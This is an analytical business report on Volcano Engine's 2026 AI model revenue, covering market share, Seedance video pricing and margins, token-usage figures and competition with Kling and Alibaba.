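At least 0.8 billion yuan of Volcano Engine's non-language revenue must have come from something other than video, because the whole Chinese market for video models was worth only 3.48 billion. Tan Dai told Cheng in June that Seedance accounted for more than half of revenue from model services, so video probably supplied between half and 73% of the total. The other non-language revenue may include some from Doubao models that companies use much like language models. Many Doubao models can read images as well as text, so IDC might count them under other types. If so, Volcano Engine's position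 in language models is somewhat better than 10.2% suggests.

Volcano Engine's share of all model revenue rose from 37.5% to 45.1% in a year, while Alibaba's rose from 21.0% to 25.2%. Everyone else's combined share fell from 41.5% to 29.7%. Both companies' shares grew by about a fifth, so their model revenue grew at about the same rate, roughly twelvefold. AIX财经 concludes that Volcano Engine gained more, which is true in percentage points.

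### Why did each token bring in more money?

IDC counted 2,857.9 trillion tokens in the first half of 2026, 5.3 times as many as a year earlier. Revenue grew almost twice as fast as that, so the average token brought in more money:

- First half of 2025: 1.07 billion yuan ÷ 536.7 trillion tokens = 2.0 yuan per million
- First half of 2026: 10.63 billion yuan ÷ 2,857.9 trillion tokens = 3.7 yuan per million

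That is an estimated rise of 86%, based on the 1.07 billion worked out backwards from IDC's growth rate. With the 1.29 billion that IDC originally announced for the first half of 2025, the starting point would be 2.4 yuan and the rise about 55%.

Most of this 86% increase came from video, which uses few tokens but has a high price per token, so it doesn't mean that customers paid 86% more for the same thing. 钛媒体 used Seedance's list prices of 28 to 46 yuan per million tokens to estimate that the market's video revenue corresponds to 76 trillion to 124 trillion tokens. That is at most 4.3% of all tokens, but video brought in almost a third of the revenue.

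If nearly all the other tokens were text, revenue from language models was about 1.8 yuan per million tokens, slightly less than the average for all models a year earlier. Some providers had raised their prices by then, but customers could choose small models that had become good enough for simple jobs.

IDC previously ranked providers by number of tokens. By that measure, Volcano Engine had 49.2% of the public-cloud market in the first half of 2025 and 49.5% for the full year, while Alibaba had 27% and then 28%. For 2026 the headline figure was share of revenue, and it isn't clear that Volcano Engine still processes half of the tokens. If it did, it would have sold about 1,300 trillion non-video tokens in six months, and its 0.51 billion yuan of language revenue would come to only 0.4 yuan per million tokens. Alibaba, with 28% of the tokens, would have earned about 2.9 yuan per million.

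The two companies' list prices are not nearly that far apart. Discounts, a larger proportion of cheap models and how IDC classifies models could explain some of the difference. But Volcano Engine's share of text tokens has probably fallen too.

### Seedance as a business

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 on 10 February 2026 and published its price for companies on 5 March, although most of them couldn't buy it until April. Making a video from scratch costs 46 yuan per million tokens, and editing one that the customer supplies costs 28 yuan. A 15-second clip at 720p, a basic high-definition format, uses about 309,000 tokens, so it costs

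0.309 × 46 = about 14 yuan,

or slightly less than 1 yuan per second.

The cost of each usable clip depends on how many clips the customer has to throw away. If one in four is usable, each usable clip costs 57 yuan. Tan estimates a cost of a few yuan per second of advertising, which is several times the list price for 720p. That would fit with customers needing a few attempts or choosing a higher resolution.

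Even with a lot of waste, this is cheap compared with filming. A conventional short drama often costs several hundred thousand yuan and sometimes more than a million, according to 王 in *单月营收超10亿元，Seedance 2.0撑起火山引擎MaaS狂奔*. Producers use Seedance for scenery, complicated transitions, and medium and long shots where viewers won't notice imperfect lip-sync. Forty minutes of such footage would take 160 clips, costing about 2,300 yuan if every clip worked the first time and about 11,000 yuan if each took five attempts. A producer who saves several days of filming would hardly notice if the price doubled. Text customers have many similar models to choose from and watch the price much more closely.

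Besides the product videos and driving footage that Tan described, companies can use Seedance for advertisements, staff training and footage for training robots (纪, 2026, *豆包2.1杀到生产现场*). These uses matter because nearly all makers of short dramas already use it. Volcano Engine hasn't published a breakdown by industry, so it is hard to tell how much the newer uses bring in.

Some of its largest customers are internet companies. Tencent is among the top three customers in China by both tokens and revenue, and the video site Bilibili is in the top ten, according to TechNode's *Overseas markets reportedly account for half of Seedance revenue* (2026). Tencent is a competitor in cloud services, so its use of Seedance is a good sign of the product's quality, but also a risk, because few companies are better able to build a replacement.

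### Delays and copyright

Demand for Seedance far exceeded supply at first. The games company CMGE said its staff often waited more than three hours for a video, even with a 499-yuan monthly subscription to Jimeng, ByteDance's consumer video app. As a result, it couldn't rely on Seedance for production. Those delays were in the early weeks of a consumer service, but business customers also worry about how many videos they can generate at once during busy periods.

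Copyright concerns also delayed sales. A model that can imitate a film's characters or an actor's face creates legal risks for its maker and for any company that publishes the result. Tan attributed the two-month delay mainly to copyright protection. Seedance was reportedly earning more than 1 billion yuan a month by early June, so the delay may have cost ByteDance a lot of revenue, though probably much less than 2 billion yuan, because the company didn't have enough chips to meet demand anyway. 王 wrote in June that compliance was attracting more attention as sales grew.

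### How much does Seedance earn?

Cheng attributed the figure of 1 billion yuan a month to unnamed sources at large technology companies. Tan told reporters later in June that the Seedance revenue figures circulating were all too high, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI从业者：字节Seedance2.0毛利率或达90%* (2026).

IDC's estimates partly support Tan. If Seedance had earned 1 billion yuan from Chinese customers in each of April, May and June, it would have taken 3 billion of the 3.48 billion yuan that China's whole video market was worth over six months. That would leave less than half a billion for all its competitors and for Seedance's own first weeks. Either the reported figures were too high or much of the money came from abroad, which IDC's figure presumably excludes.

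The share of revenue from abroad is also uncertain. 王 wrote in early June that the revenue came mainly from China and parts of Asia, because overseas access wasn't fully open. Later that month, Tan said overseas markets made up almost half of Seedance's business. TechNode reported that they made up half by November, and that overseas revenue had grown nearly fivefold in six months. If both Tan and TechNode are right, either most of the overseas growth had happened by late June or sales in China grew almost as fast afterwards.

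### Competition from Kling

Kuaishou's Kling is the competitor with the clearest figures. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1.5 billion yuan, about a third of Volcano Engine's estimated non-language revenue, although the comparison is rough because Kling's figure includes subscriptions from individual users. More than 850 million yuan of Kling's revenue came in the second quarter, which implies growth of about 30% from the first. Kling grew even though Seedance 2.0 became available to most companies at the start of the second quarter.

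Kling also raised nearly $3 billion in July at a valuation of about $18 billion. Its 3.0 version can produce 4K video directly, which film and advertising companies want.

ByteDance planned to release Seedance 2.5 in July. It was designed to generate 30 seconds of video in one shot, accept up to 50 reference files, and change part of a picture while leaving the rest alone. Partial editing could save customers a lot of money, since they wouldn't have to pay for a whole new clip to correct one detail. By October some film and television companies were trying a 4K version, according to DoNews.

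Volcano Engine can keep its prices high only while customers believe that Seedance is clearly better. Prices for text models fell quickly once several companies offered similar ones.

### 180 trillion tokens a day, or 16 trillion?

In June 2026 Volcano Engine reported that companies and consumers were using 180 trillion Doubao tokens a day. IDC's total for all providers works out at

2,857.9 trillion ÷ 181 days = 15.8 trillion a day.

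Volcano Engine therefore reported 11 times as many tokens as the entire market had a year earlier, when it held about half of that market. Huanqiu reported that the company presented the 180 trillion figure alongside its 49.5% market share at its June conference, which could give the impression that both figures described the same business.

Part of the gap is a matter of timing, because Volcano Engine's figure is for June and IDC's is an average over six months. Doubao's daily use was just over 30 trillion tokens in late September 2025, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Pulls Ahead in China’s AI Cloud Race* (2025), and passed 100 trillion in March 2026, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026). Its average for the half-year was probably around 110 trillion, or seven times IDC's total. (Cheng writes that June's 180 trillion was 50%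 higher than at the end of 2025. That can't be right if use was about 100 trillion in March. The comparison was probably with April, when the figure was 120 trillion.)

ByteDance's own use explains nearly all of the rest, because IDC doesn't count it, as Cheng notes. If Volcano Engine still had half of the outside market, it would have sold about 8 trillion tokens a day, or 7% of Doubao's average use, and the other 93% would be mostly ByteDance's own.

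It is less clear how ByteDance uses so many tokens. Doubao had more than 382 million monthly users in the first half of the year, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). If outside customers used 15 trillion tokens a day by June and the chatbot used the remaining 165 trillion, it would have averaged about 430,000 tokens a day for every monthly user, including those who didn't open it that day.

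An ordinary conversation uses far fewer tokens. Suppose someone asks ten questions of 50 tokens each and gets answers of 300 tokens. The model rereads the whole conversation at every turn, so the conversation uses about 19,000 tokens. Each user would need to have 22 of these conversations a day. A web search uses more, perhaps 30,000 tokens if the model reads ten pages, but the chatbot is still unlikely to account for most of the total. A large part probably comes from work that users never see, such as checking and labelling the videos people upload to Douyin.

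China's National Data Administration put the whole country's use at more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March, when Doubao's was more than 100 trillion. DoNews reported at the time that most of Doubao's use was in China, so ByteDance would have accounted for something like 70% of the national total, mostly by using its own models.

The 180 trillion figure is still useful for judging how much ByteDance can save by running models efficiently, but it is a very poor indicator of sales. Outside customers probably account for a smaller share of the total than in 2025, because Doubao's total use grew about elevenfold in the year to June, while the outside market grew only about fivefold between the two half-years.

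### Targets that kept rising

Volcano Engine's 2025 revenue from model services was around 1.5 billion yuan, according to Cheng. This agrees well with IDC's figures, which imply about 0.4 billion in the first half and therefore about 1.1 billion in the second. Revenue then more than quadrupled to 4.8 billion in the first half of 2026.

At the end of 2025, the company's target for 2026 was 10 billion yuan. It raised the target almost every month, and by April the target was 15 billion. In June, Tan wouldn't confirm that number but said the company had raised its target and would certainly meet the original one. On 30 October there were reports that it had raised the target again, from 15 billion, though 钛媒体 does not give the new figure.

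Volcano Engine would need to earn 10.2 billion yuan in the second half, or 1.7 billion a month, to reach 15 billion for the year. It was probably earning more than that by the end of July, when DoNews put annualised revenue from ByteDance's large models at $4 billion (about 27 billion yuan), or 2.3 billion yuan a month. If sales stayed at that level until December, Volcano Engine's total for the year would exceed 18 billion yuan.

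This is only a rough guide. The $4 billion may include subscriptions that don't count towards Volcano Engine's target. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* gave the same number in November, but it may have the same origin, so it isn't necessarily independent support. (The same article put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at $105 billion.)

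ByteDance does not publish Volcano Engine's total revenue, so the closest substitute is research firms' estimates of its AI cloud revenue. Frost & Sullivan's figures imply that this was about 8 billion yuan in 2025, with model services making up 19%. For the first half of 2026, they imply less than 12.2 billion yuan, with model services making up at least 39%. When the *Financial Times* wrote about Volcano Engine's AI business, most of it was renting out chips. A year later, selling models was becoming nearly as important and may already have overtaken chip rental.

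### Is it making money?

Volcano Engine's gross margin on model services was above 55% in the first half of 2026, according to 钛媒体, which cites only media reports. 钛媒体 argues that a company buying market share with subsidies couldn't have a margin that high. This is a good argument for the model business as a whole, but some models could still be losing money.

Seedance probably raises the average gross margin. 凤凰网科技 cites an earlier report that put Seedance's margin at 70%, and several people working in AI estimated 90%. A clip that sells for 14 yuan costs Volcano Engine about 4 yuan to produce at a 70% margin, and 1.40 yuan at 90%.

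The two estimates imply very different margins on Volcano Engine's other models. If Seedance supplies 60% of model revenue and the overall margin is 55%, a 70% margin on Seedance would leave the other models with a combined margin of about 33%. A 90% margin on Seedance would leave them with less than 3%, so Volcano Engine would barely be covering the direct cost of its language, image and speech models. The overall margin may be well above 55%, which would leave more for the other models, but margins on text could still be very thin.

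A 55% margin on 4.8 billion yuan is a gross profit of 2.6 billion yuan, or about $390 million. ByteDance's net profit over the same six months was $20 billion, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026). The gross profit also has to cover salespeople and a share of the research that produced the models. 王 wrote in June that it was still unclear how profitable the business would be, given its growing spending on computing power and research.

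### How does this compare with Alibaba?

Alibaba's cloud business took in 61 billion yuan in the September quarter, according to ITBear's *阿里AI云与算力服务季度收入609.73亿元，同比增53%* (2026). That is nearly 13 times what Volcano Engine earned from models in six months. Revenue from Alibaba's AI products had reached an annual rate of more than $10 billion by November, according to ITBear, compared with an estimated $4 billion for ByteDance.

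Alibaba's figure includes a lot of rented computing power, while ByteDance's seems to cover mainly models. ByteDance was probably ahead in models and applications. Alibaba's annualised revenue from them had passed 16 billion yuan in August, when ByteDance's was about 27 billion. Model services also matter much more to Volcano Engine than to Alibaba, which could lose first place in language models without much effect on its financial results.

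### Catching up in language models

Tan said in June that language models were more important than video in the long run and that he hoped they would make up more of sales. IDC's ranking shows how far Volcano Engine had to go, but it barely covers the company's best language model, Doubao 2.1. This was the first version that Tan considers competitive in coding, and it came out on 23 June, a week before the ranking period ended. The phone maker OPPO, the appliance maker Midea and the office-software company WPS had already tested it and begun using it, according to 纪. IDC's figures for the second half will be a much better guide to whether customers prefer it.

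They may be hard customers to win. IDC thinks AI coding and other early uses are close to saturation, so a newcomer would increasingly have to take business from Alibaba and Zhipu instead of finding new users. In early November, TechNode also reported that ByteDance had tightened its employees' access to two American coding tools, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, even for those who paid for it themselves. The company may have been worried about security, but some of its programmers evidently wanted a competitor's product enough to pay for it themselves.

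In September ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, promised more resources for corporate customers, saying that agents had become practical enough to need close integration with models and workplace software, according to Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature*. In November the company gave outside developers access to a Doubao model that can watch, listen and talk at the same time during a video call, ITBear reported. The model could suit customer service, where Alibaba's language models are already well established.
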